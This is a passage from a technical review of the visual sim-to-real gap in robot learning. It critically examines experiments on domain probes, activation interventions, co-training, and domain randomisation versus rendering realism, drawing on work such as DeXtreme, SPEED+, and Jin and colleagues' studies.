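The visual gap on a real hand is even harder to measure without markers. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained a similar system at NVIDIA and could measure their pose estimator precisely only in simulation, where its average rotation error was 5.3°. They tested it indirectly on the real hand by requiring the cube to stay within 0.4 radians (23°) of a target for ten frames in a row before the target counted as reached. With this requirement, the average number of targets reached in a row fell from about 25 to 19 in trials over three days, and from 38.4 to 33.3 in simulation. Random jumps in the estimate are therefore unlikely to have produced most of the successes. But the same estimator was apparently also used to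 judge whether the cube had reached its target, so the test would not reveal a constant error.

### Matching the scenes

A matched test keeps the content fixed by showing the same states in two versions, A and B, and averaging the differences:

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(π(xᵢᴮ), yᵢ) − ℓ(π(xᵢᴬ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢᴬ and xᵢᴮ are the two images of state i, and yᵢ is the correct output for both. If only the renderer differs between the versions, Δ measures the effect of changing it. Matching also reduces the number of images needed, because a difficult scene is usually difficult in both versions. If the errors on the two versions have a correlation of 0.9 and equal spread, 100 matched pairs estimate Δ as precisely as 1,000 unmatched images from each renderer.

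The network may make different errors on the two versions even when the average difference is zero, so the tester should also compare its outputs pair by pair. Mayer and colleagues' lighting experiment and Liu and colleagues' simulated cameras kept the scenes fixed across versions, but used only simulated images.

### Swapping the images on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues used the agent trained with pixel noise to control the arm of a real Baxter robot, in a setup matched to the simulator. The arm moved in a vertical plane in front of a white sheet. They cropped the camera images, added a border copied from the simulator's screen, and adjusted the camera so that the arm appeared in the right place. Although the agent reached the target about half the time in simulation, it never did so on the robot. It responded consistently to particular images, but with the wrong movements.

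They then kept the same robot and network but replaced the camera images with simulated ones. Sensors measured the real arm's joint angles, and the simulator drew the arm in the same pose. The network used each simulated image to select the next movement, which the real arm carried out. The success rate was now consistent with the one in simulation.

To see what this separates, let J(arm, images) be the success rate for a given arm and type of image. The total drop then has two parts:

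J(sim, rendered) − J(real, camera)
= [ J(sim, rendered) − J(real, rendered) ] + [ J(real, rendered) − J(real, camera) ]

The first bracket compares two arms that receive the same type of image, so it measures the loss from the dynamics gap. The second compares two types of image on the same real arm, so it measures the loss from the visual gap. In this experiment, the first loss was close to zero and the second was about 50 percentage points. The small dynamics gap is not surprising, since the arm moved in small steps without touching anything. Pushing or grasping an object would be a harder test of the dynamics.

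Zhang and colleagues don't give an exact success rate or the number of attempts for the run with rendered images. But the agent failed completely on camera images, and the contrast is large enough to support their conclusion that the images caused the failure. This doesn't show that the agent had overfitted to the renderer, because a slightly misplaced camera would also change the images. They list camera position as a possible cause, along with distorted colours and shapes. The agent on the real robot had never trained on shifted images. In their simulated tests, shifting the image by up to 40 pixels on a 160 × 320 screen lowered the success rate of the agent trained with random starting poses from 36.0% to 22.5%, which makes camera position a plausible cause.

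*Modular Deep Q Networks for Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies*, a 2016 follow-up, reports that reaching skills learned with another very simple simulator transferred to the real Baxter arm, so the crude drawings did not make transfer impossible.

For an image swap, the tester has to know the state of everything the rendered images need to show. Joint sensors are enough for an arm moving through free space, but the tester also has to track the positions of any loose objects. If the tracking is inaccurate, the images show the wrong scene and the robot's score drops. The calculation would then count that drop as part of the dynamics gap, even though a measurement error caused it.

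### Ranking policies on recorded data

A network that estimates a position is easy to test on recorded real images, as long as someone has measured the correct positions. A policy that picks up objects is harder to test this way, because many actions can lead to a successful grasp and the recording shows the outcome of only one.

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) presents a way around this for policies based on a Q-function. A Q-function estimates the future reward from an image and a possible action, and the robot chooses the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's task, the robot received a reward of 1 if it picked up any object from a bin and 0 otherwise, so the Q-function estimated the chance of a successful grasp.

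In a recorded episode that ended in success, every action must have left success possible. In a failed episode, at least one action may have ruined the attempt, but the recording doesn't show which one. Irpan and colleagues therefore checked whether the Q-function gives higher values to actions from successful episodes than to recorded actions in general:

SoftOPC = (average Q in successful episodes) − (average Q in all episodes)

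Suppose 40% of the episodes succeeded, with an average Q of 0.8, and the rest failed, with an average Q of 0.5. The overall average is 0.62, so the score is 0.8 − 0.62 = 0.18. A network that gives everything the same value scores zero, however high that value is.

They computed this score for 15 grasping models on 4,000 real episodes, then measured each model's success rate in 714 real grasps. The results for six of the models were:

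| Training | SoftOPC | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no randomisation | 0.056 | 17% |
| Simulation, mild randomisation | 0.072 | 37% |
| Simulation, heavy randomisation | 0.040 | 35% |
| Simulation, with images translated to a standard simulated look | 0.113 | 66% |
| Mild randomisation, then 5,000 real grasps | 0.152 | 84% |
| Translated images, then 5,000 real grasps | 0.159 | 91% |

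Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between score and real success was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. A straight line fitted to the scores explained 91% of the variation in success rates. The usual training error was not a useful guide, since models with a larger error on the recorded data tended to grasp better.

The test was less reliable for models trained only in simulation, which matter most for detecting a visual gap. For the seven such models, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.86, and a linear fit explains about 66% of the variation. The best of the seven had the highest score, but the model with heavy randomisation scored lower than the one without any, although it grasped twice as often. Some of the method's overall accuracy comes from distinguishing models trained on real data from those trained only in simulation.

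Irpan and colleagues do not report how often the 15 models succeeded in simulation, so their results don't show whether the score ranks them better than simulated success would. The results do show that a selection method can work in simulation and fail on real data. One alternative measure, based on how much worse each recorded action looked than the policy's preferred one, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with success on the training objects in simulation, but only 0.50 with real success.

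A low score on recorded data can have causes other than the camera. The recorded outcomes depend on real friction and contact, so a Q-function trained on wrong physics may misjudge an action even if it processes the image correctly. The recordings also come from other policies, which may have reached different situations than the tested policy would. However, the choice of recordings seems to matter little. Irpan and colleagues used data from two policies, with success rates of 28% and 51%, and the score still tracked real success when they used either policy's data alone. The method requires a Q-function, which many policies trained on demonstrations don't have.

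Real images can expose some errors even without labels. Handa and colleagues' estimator marks the eight corners of the cube in each camera image. Their software calculates a pose from these points, projects the cube's corners back into the image, and discards that camera's estimate if the two sets of corners disagree. They used this check to filter estimates while the robot was running, but one could also compare how often it rejects real and simulated images. More rejections on real images would be a warning sign. A low rejection rate would be weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all eight corners can be wrong but still fit a single pose.

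### A real camera and a mock-up

Real images are sometimes unavailable. A spacecraft that refuels a satellite or removes debris has to find the target's position and orientation, but collecting thousands of labelled pictures of that target in orbit is impractical. The European Space Agency (ESA) says on its competition page that road tests like those used for cars are not possible in space.

*SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) has 59,960 rendered images of the Tango satellite, 80% for training and 20% for validation. Its test images are 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model of the satellite, taken in a dark room at Stanford. One robot arm holds the model and another moves the camera. Twelve tracking cameras and the robots' own sensors measure the position and orientation of the model and the camera, to within millimetres and less than a degree at close range. These measurements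 solve much of the labelling problem that affected the pictures of the robot hand.

The lighting imitates conditions in orbit. For 6,740 images, light boxes reproduced the diffuse sunlight that the Earth reflects, at varying brightness. For the other 2,791, an arc lamp produced a direct beam as strong as sunlight in space. Scoring the two sets separately can help narrow down the cause of a failure. A network that fails only under the arc lamp, for instance, may have trouble with hard shadows or overexposed highlights.

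The older SPEED dataset had only 300 test pictures of the satellite model, taken from a narrow range of viewpoints. The *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) reports that SPEED's rendered and real images shared one camera model, so a difference in focal length could not explain a drop in accuracy. For SPEED+, Park and colleagues sampled the satellite's orientations evenly from all possible ones, so the test no longer depends on a few convenient views.

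In SPEED+, the rendered validation images measure the scene gap. The camera pictures of the physical model show the renderer gap, along with any effects of flaws in the model and differences in viewpoint. Park and colleagues' baseline tests confirmed that the loss of accuracy on camera pictures is hard to remove.

They also masked the robot arm, tracking cameras and lit light boxes in the raw pictures, and tried to make the result look like a picture taken in space. Without the masking, a network might use these objects as shortcuts to work out the satellite's pose. They released the test images without labels because a real mission would not have labelled pictures of its target before launch.

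However, the model differs from the real satellite. Its maker left out some details, the solar cells are printed on vinyl, and imitation blankets cover the body. Because of these materials, a network could fail the test but work in orbit, or pass the test but fail on the real surfaces. At half the distance, the half-scale model fills the same area of the image as the full-sized satellite, but the lens may blur it differently. Park and colleagues call the pictures a "weaker surrogate" for images from space.

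Researchers can also use a fixed set of camera pictures to compare renderers or training methods. *SPIN* (2024) presents another generator of spacecraft images and reports that its images leave a smaller gap to real images in pose estimation than existing synthetic datasets do. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) uses the SPEED+ pictures to test a network trained on several related tasks at once, which should discourage it from learning features found only in synthetic images. But if researchers keep choosing methods by their scores on the same pictures, the methods may become tuned to this spacecraft model, room and lamps.

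## Detecting it inside the network

Tests on other images measure how much worse a network performs, but they rarely show what has changed inside it. Comparing its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, can help locate the change. Most methods for doing this don't need the correct answers for the real images, so a tester can use ordinary camera recordings without measuring where the objects were.

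### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to show what information they contain. Here its task is to tell which of two domains, simulation or reality, an image comes from:

1. Freeze the policy and run it on equal numbers of simulated and real images.
2. Record one layer's activations for each image, labelled 0 for simulated and 1 for real.
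3. Train the probe on the recordings from some of the episodes.
4. Measure its error on the remaining episodes.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe tested on frames from its own training episodes could score well by recognising the episode. The two domains should also show matching scenes, or the probe may separate them by content.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, turn the error of the best such classifier into a distance between the domains:

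distance = 2 · (1 − 2·err)

If the classifier can only guess, err is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it never makes a mistake, the distance is 2, the maximum.

They tried this on software that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. It learned from financial news and had to work on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the text:

| Representation | Distance between domains | Training loss | Error on biomedical text |
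|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Learned correspondences between the domains | 0.211 | 0.07 | 21.6% |

Using the original features, a classifier could tell the domains apart with an error of only about 5%. The random projection made the domains hard to tell apart, but it also discarded much of what the task needed, and the software did far worse with it than with the original features. The distance between the domains is therefore a poor guide to performance by itself.

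### The bound on real-world error

A later paper, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gives the relationship between this kind of distance and the error in the new domain. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a grasp will succeed, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4·√[ (2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ] + λ

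- h is a classifier from some fixed family, for example all linear classifiers that take a given layer's activations as input.
- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in the source domain (simulation) and the target domain (reality).
- U_S and U_T are samples of m unlabelled images from each domain.
- d̂ is twice the largest difference between the two samples in how often any two classifiers from the family disagree.
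- v is the family's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible it is. The square-root term allows for the limited number of images.
- λ is the smallest total error, simulated plus real, that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. The real error of h is at most the real error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on real images. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on simulated images by at most ½·d, by the definition of d, the distance between the full domains. Their disagreement rate on simulated images is at most the sum of their simulated errors. Adding these up gives the bound, with the square-root term covering the difference between d and d̂.

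The bound is too loose to predict a robot's error rate. With 512 features per image, a linear classifier has a VC dimension of 513, and reducing the square-root term to 0.1 would take about 29 million images from each domain. If a linear probe separates the domains perfectly, ½·d̂ is 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The policy may still work, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

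A small measured distance is not a guarantee either. Finding the best possible classifier is computationally intractable, so testers train an ordinary one, which may miss differences that a better one would find. Ben-David and colleagues warn that the result is then not a valid upper bound on the error.

The term λ is the most important one for shortcuts, and measuring it requires labelled real data. In the mug example, the position of the bright spot has the same average and variance in simulation and in reality. If the noise is normally distributed, a probe given only this position can do no better than chance at telling the two domains apart, so the distance between them is zero. But λ is large, because the position is informative only in simulation and no predictor based on it alone works well in both domains.

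### Comparing activation statistics

Testers can also compare the activations without training a classifier. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its activations:

FID = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr( Σ_S + Σ_T − 2·(Σ_S Σ_T)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2023) applied this to Duckietown, a model town for small robot cars, with 6,000 images from each simulated map and 10,000 real ones. The score indicated a clear difference in appearance.

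FID normally uses the activations of Inception v3, a network trained on photographs. That network may respond to details that the policy ignores and miss ones the policy depends on. Using the policy's own activations in the same formula avoids this mismatch.

Covariances can differ between simulation and reality even when the averages match. In the mug example, the apparent handle position and the spot each have the same mean and variance in both domains. But their covariance is 1 in simulation, because both follow the mug's orientation, and 0 in reality. Comparing each feature separately would miss this difference, and a linear probe given both features would do little better than chance at telling the domains apart.

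### Filtering out fine detail

Several renderer artefacts, including leftover grain and overly crisp edges, appear mostly in an image's fine detail. A Fourier transform can split an image into coarse and fine parts, x = x_low + x_high. The tester then gives the frozen policy only x_low and measures how much its action changes.

*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) used such a filter on discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from photographs. Removing the fine detail changed their predictions, which suggests that they used it as a shortcut. The paper also describes replacing the fine detail in generated images with that of real ones. For a robot, the equivalent would be to combine x_low from a rendering with x_high from a photograph of the same scene. The two images have to line up closely, or the swap adds outlines in the wrong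 places.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained and tested image classifiers on filtered photographs and filtered AI-generated images. If the fine detail in the generated images is unrealistic, removing it should narrow the performance gap between classifiers trained on the two types of image. But this method trains a new network on each filtered version, so it shows how useful the remaining detail can be, not how much an existing network relies on it.

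Filtering also removes genuine cues, such as the edge of a thin handle, and makes images look unlike anything in training. For example, some of Dai and colleagues' agents apparently mistook a blurred patch for the target, which led to misleading saliency maps. As a control, the tester can add random noise that changes the pixels as much as the filter does. The filter also leaves broad artefacts, such as a baked-in reflection, largely intact.

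### Information that a network contains but does not use

A probe may separate simulated from real activations perfectly even if the difference has no effect on the policy's actions, because the probe is trained separately from the policy and its accuracy depends only on what the activations contain. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the original network uses the information.

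His review describes several ways to check what a probe's high accuracy means. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, because even random features carry a lot of information. Simulated and camera images often differ so obviously that an untrained network's activations may be enough to separate them. Another check is to train the probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. If it also does well on these, its original accuracy may come from its own flexibility, a problem linear probes are less prone to than more complex ones. But even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present in the network.

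Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing information from BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and deleted the direction w that it used from each activation vector h:

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)·w

They then trained a new probe on the result, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

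| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing the detailed part of speech hurt it severely, although part of the loss came from deleting 585 directions. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt performance was only about 0.09. These tests covered one layer, so BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

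Deleting a direction can also remove other properties that correlate with the target property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the network the correct labels for the target property and retraining its output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes methods that should delete less unrelated information.

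Robot policies can also contain information about an instruction without that information controlling their actions, as the title of *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) suggests. The paper examined two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, by keeping the scene fixed and changing only which object the instruction named.

### Removing and inserting an artefact

To show that a policy uses an artefact, the tester has to change the artefact and measure how the action changes. The cleanest way is to render the same scene with and without it. Moving the artefact, as suggested earlier for the spot on the mug, is more informative, because the tester can predict from the shortcut how far and in which direction the action should change. With the weight of 0.98 from the worked example, moving the spot by one unit should change the predicted orientation by 0.98.

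When the artefact is hard to edit in the image, the tester can intervene on the activations instead. The difference between the average activations with and without the artefact gives a direction v. Two experiments are then possible:

- Remove v from the activations on simulated images. If the actions change more than after removing a random direction, the policy was using something along v.
- Add v to the activations on real images. If the policy now acts as it does when the artefact is present, v is enough to produce that behaviour.

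*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction between erasing information and patching in activations from another input. Patching tests whether the information is sufficient for the behaviour.

These interventions work on current robot policies. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found directions related to speed and movement, and changed a policy's behaviour by activating them, both in simulation and on a physical arm. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) counts an internal feature as a mechanism only if changing it has the expected effect when the policy runs. This standard also makes sense for renderer artefacts, because a small change in one action may disappear or grow over the following steps.

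Similarity scores can't replace these experiments. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) measured both how much the activations in GR00T N1.7 changed with the instruction and which activations affected the output. The two measures disagreed for words about direction.

### Wei and colleagues' block-pushing policies

A policy may also benefit from distinguishing simulated images from real ones. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied co-training, or training one policy on a mixture of simulated and real data. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block into a target position, using images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera. A person controlled the arm for the real demonstrations, while planning software produced the simulated ones using simplified physics. A policy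 trained on 50 real demonstrations alone succeeded in 10 of 20 real attempts. With simulated data added, the best policy succeeded in 19 of 20.

They trained probes to tell simulation from reality at two places in four of the policies, just after the images had been processed and at the last activation before the output:

| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Share of real data in training | Probe accuracy, image features | Probe accuracy, final activation |
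|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 75% | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 93% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the policies learned that the domain matters for choosing an action, because the networks kept information about the domain that they could have discarded before the output. The probes alone don't establish this, because a network may keep information it doesn't use if nothing in training favours discarding it. The final activation also has to encode the action, and the human and the planner moved the block differently, so a probe might identify the domain from the actions alone.

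Their stronger evidence comes from changing the images. They built a second simulator to stand in for reality, with warmer light, shadows and more realistic physics, and collected 50 demonstrations there to combine with 2,000 from the first simulator. Since both domains were simulated, they could remove the visual gap or the physics gap separately:

| Physics in the two simulators | Change | Effect on success |
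|---|---|---|
| Different | Remove the visual gap | Lower |
| Different | Remove the visual gap but add a label naming the simulator | Recovers |
| Same | Remove the visual gap | Higher |

When the physics differed, the same image could require two different pushes. The visual gap indicated which one was right, and the label replaced that information when the images matched. When the physics was the same, information about the domain was less useful, so the visual gap was mainly a hindrance. The recovery with the label is particularly convincing because the label adds only the name of the simulator.

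The loss from removing the visual gap was slight, however. Wei and colleagues tested policies on up to 200 attempts, with a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the reversal between the two physics conditions is better evidence than the size of any one difference. Larger visual gaps also generally lowered success. Removing the physics gap had a bigger effect, producing a policy 15.5% better than one trained with the smallest nonzero physics gap they tested. Pushing depends heavily on friction, though, and physics may matter less for a firm grasp.

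### Alignment and separation in Lei and colleagues' experiments

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, offer a theory of how much the two domains should overlap inside a co-trained policy. Their policies are diffusion models, which start from a random action and remove the noise step by step. At each step, the best possible policy averages the correction suggested by the real data and the one suggested by the simulated data. The weight on the real data is

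ŵ = w·p_T(a, z) / [ w·p_T(a, z) + (1 − w)·p_S(a, z) ]

Here w is the share of real data in training, a is the partly denoised action and z is the network's representation of the current image. The density p_T is high when the real training data include similar combinations of a and z, and p_S is high when the simulated training data do. For example, if w is 0.1 and both densities are equal, the real data get a weight of 0.1. If p_T is 20 times as large as p_S, the weight rises to 0.69.

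This leads to three cases:

- Disjoint: simulated and real images have entirely different representations. On a real image p_S is close to zero, so the policy ignores the simulated data and learns nothing from them.
- Partly aligned: the representations are close but still distinguishable. The policy can use simulated examples to fill gaps while giving more weight to real ones.
- Overlapping: the representations are the same, but the correct actions differ. The policy can't tell which domain it is in and produces a mixture of simulated and real actions.

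Lei and colleagues trained a small network on about 30 target examples and 3,000 source examples, and it behaved as predicted in all three cases. They then trained policies to fit a nut onto a peg, hang up a mug and put a mug away, using 50 human demonstrations from the target domain and about 3,000 generated demonstrations from simulation. The target was either the real world or a second simulator that differed in appearance, physics or both.

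Two-layer probes identified the domain with nearly 100% accuracy in every setting, even when the representations seemed to overlap in two-dimensional plots. Lei and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, so part of this accuracy may have little to do with what the policies learned.

They also measured alignment by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of activations would have to move to match the other. Better alignment generally went with higher success, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. But when the simulators differed only in physics, the correlation could be negative. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse in that case than when the simulators also differed in appearance. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the similar images, which made it harder for the policies to distinguish the simulators.

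The probe results complicate this explanation, because the probes distinguished the simulators almost perfectly in the physics-only setting too. If the explanation is right, the activations encoded which simulator was in use, but the policies did not make good use of that information.

The correlations may also be confounded, because the policies differed in their share of real data, which can affect alignment and success independently. To test alignment more directly, Lei and colleagues added a training term that pushed the two domains apart. Success fell from 85% to 79%, from 44% to 41.5% and from 27% to 21.5% on the three tasks. If each rate comes from 200 attempts, the average loss of about 5 points is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

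The real robot provides a clearer result. Lei and colleagues tried adding a domain label, training the rest of the representation to be similar in both domains, and doing both. Over three tasks and three shares of real data, the successes out of 270 attempts were:

| Training | Successes |
|---|---|
| Plain co-training | 104 |
| With a domain label | 109 |
| With alignment | 103 |
| With both | 141 |

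Neither change helped much alone, but together they raised the success rate from 39% to 52%. This fits the theory that a co-trained policy benefits from having similar task features across domains and a separate signal for which domain an image comes from.

### What the difference means without real training data

A policy trained only in simulation can't learn how to act on that signal. Suppose an internal feature c is 0 for every simulated image and 1 for every real one, and the action is

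action = W·z + u·c

where z now stands for the other features, and W and u are weights. During training in simulation c is always 0, so u has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value unless another training term shrinks it. On the real robot c is 1, and every action shifts by this arbitrary amount. With co-training, real demonstrations give u a training signal, so it can settle at the difference between the correct real and simulated actions.

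The same probe accuracy therefore means different things for the two kinds of policy. A co-trained policy that separates the domains may have learned to adjust its actions to the real world. In a policy trained only in simulation, the separation shows that real images produce activations unlike those in training, which is harmless if u is close to zero. The tester can check whether it is harmless by taking the activations on real images and removing the direction that separates the domains. If the actions barely change, that direction is not causing the robot's errors. The policy may still depend on a shortcut like the spot on the mug, which looks the same in both domains.

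## Reducing it by changing the training images

Engineers can make a network less dependent on the renderer by varying the training images so widely that a real image looks like just another variation. They can also make the training images look as much like the real camera's images as possible.

Varying the training images moves settings from φ into ξ, so training discourages the network from relying on them. Making the images more realistic keeps φ fixed but closer to the real camera, so what the network learns from it is more likely to hold on the robot.

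Randomising the simulated images requires no real images and no exact knowledge of where the robot will work, but someone has to decide what to vary and how much. James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, argue that randomisation can make learning harder than necessary, because the policy has to cope with arbitrary changes in appearance while it learns the task.

Advocates of realism prefer to reduce the differences between simulated and real images by rendering more realistically. Schlachter, DeFanti and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Photo Realism for Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Data*, write that the most realistic renderer available is usually the best way to remove these differences. But their renderer took minutes per image at its highest quality and seconds at its lowest. Adding lens and sensor effects to finished renderings is a faster way to make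 them more realistic, and it helped several object detectors.

### Randomising one factor at a time

Jin and colleagues tested both strategies in more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. Their policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model built around a seven-billion-parameter language model. It learned to press a bell, put a cup on a coaster, hit a block with a hammer, stack two bowls and pick up two bottles. Each training set had 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real data. The policy's visual input came from a single colour camera.

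The real tests started from a plain setup with a white background, no clutter and the same objects as in training. Jin and colleagues then changed the background, the lighting, the objects or the number of distracting objects, one at a time. Each training set went through 260 trials per task, or 520 for the cup. They also tested the policies in simulation with textures, objects, lighting, table heights and camera positions that training had not included. The table gives success rates averaged over the five tasks:

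| Randomised in training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| Height, camera and distracting objects | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Height, camera and lighting | 44.8% | 30.8% |
| Height, camera and background | 46.2% | 34.2% |
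| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

The three rows that combine height and camera with one other factor are less certain than the rest, because their published trial counts for the bell task are identical to those for the bottles and don't match the bell's success rates.

Varying the table height and camera position helped most, although the table moved by at most 3 cm and the camera by at most 1 cm. Jin and colleagues suggest that these variations teach the policy to adapt its movements to what it sees. Without them, a policy can learn a fixed conversion from image positions to arm positions, as Dai and colleagues' agents apparently did. This conversion is always slightly off on the robot, because nobody can place a real camera and table exactly as in the simulator. If this explanation is right, the largest gains came from tolerance to small placement errors and had little to do with renderer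 artefacts.

The results for background and lighting are more relevant to the renderer. In the plain setup, the policy trained without randomisation succeeded in 14 of 120 real trials. Randomising the lighting raised this to 26, and randomising the background raised it to 28, even though neither varied in these trials. So the policies had become more tolerant of real images in general, not just of unusual backgrounds and lighting. Randomising table height alone led to 50 successes, and randomising all five factors together led to 61.

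Jin and colleagues also changed some factors at every frame instead of once per episode. On the real robot, this added an average of 5.9 percentage points for camera position, 5.6 for the background and 0.8 for lighting. They kept the table height and distracting objects fixed within each episode, because changing them would have disrupted the movement.

They attribute the gain to less overfitting to static scenes, but the number of variations may matter too. With 100 demonstrations, one background per episode gives the network only 100 backgrounds, while a new background in each frame gives it thousands. Tobin and colleagues' detector lost accuracy when trained on fewer than 1,000 sets of textures.

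### Three levels of rendering

To test realism, Jin and colleagues rendered the training images at three levels, with all five factors randomised. The low level had no ray tracing. The medium level had ray tracing with 4 samples per pixel and light paths of up to 4 steps. The high level had 32 samples, paths of up to 8 steps and a denoiser. A fourth training set combined high-level rendering with absurd physics, including almost no friction and about one two-hundredth of normal gravity. Their trial counts give these success rates on the real robot:

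| Training images | Bell | Cup | Hammer | Bowls | Bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.1% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Medium | 46.2% | 23.1% | 7.7% | 55.0% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| High | 49.6% | 41.0% | 11.5% | 63.1% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| High, absurd physics | 40.4% | 36.2% | 2.7% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 30.1% |

Jin and colleagues call the improvement in success rate beyond the medium level marginal, which is fair for the bell, the hammer and the bottles (3 to 5 points) but not for the cup (18 points). On average, going from medium to high added half as much as going from low to medium. The high level changed the samples, the light paths and the denoiser together, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

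These figures also suggest that variety and realism work best together. The comparison of randomised factors apparently used the high level, since its success rates with all five factors randomised match that level's. If so, realistic rendering without randomisation gave 7% success, full randomisation with crude rendering gave 15%, and both together gave 38%.

Jin and colleagues conclude that realistic images matter more than realistic physics. But the absurd physics lowered the success rate as much on average as dropping to medium rendering did, and there is no common scale for comparing the two kinds of change. The policies also learned by copying successful demonstrations, so wrong physics could affect them only through the movements in those demonstrations. It lowered the success rate more on tasks where grip and contact matter, by half for the bottles and by three quarters for the hammer.

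### Reinforcement learning and the gap between simulated and real success

In a further experiment, the policy practised in simulation after learning from the demonstrations. It attempted the same task several times, and the training algorithm compared the reward R_i of each attempt with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets a score of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.

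Practice in a simulator without randomisation raised average real-world success from 5.6% to 33.4%, almost as high as imitation with all five factors randomised. This is surprising because the practice added no new visual variation to the training images. The policy may have learned to correct its own mistakes by experiencing their consequences, so that a small perception error no longer made an attempt fail. Practice with randomisation raised real-world success to 42.8%.

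The next table compares simulated and real success for the policies trained with randomisation:

| Task | Imitation, simulation | Imitation, real | With practice, simulation | With practice, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowls | 65% | 63.1% | 68% | 64.6% |
| Bell | 54% | 49.6% | 60% | 50.8% |
| Cup | 44% | 41.0% | 87% | 51.4% |
| Bottles | 52% | 23.8% | 67% | 30.8% |
| Hammer | 49% | 11.5% | 72% | 16.2% |

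The simulated tests are a good guide to which factors to randomise. Averaged over the tasks, they rank the ten training sets in the same order as the real trials. But they don't reliably predict how well a particular task will go. With imitation, the hammer task did better in simulation than the cup task, but on the robot the cup task succeeded more than three times as often.

The fall in the hammer task's success rate from 49% to 11.5% can't all be due to the images. Swinging a hammer also depends on grip and contact, and Jin and colleagues did not separate their effects from that of the visual gap. Clutter is not the main reason either, because the policy succeeded in only 3 of 20 real attempts even in the plain setup.

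Reinforcement learning with randomisation also widened the gap between simulation and the robot. Compared with imitation alone, average success was 18 points higher in simulation but only 5 points higher on the robot. The policy may have learned some behaviour that helps only in the simulator. However, Jin and colleagues also changed how the policy outputs its actions for these runs, so reinforcement learning is not the only difference.

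### Earlier experiments on image quality

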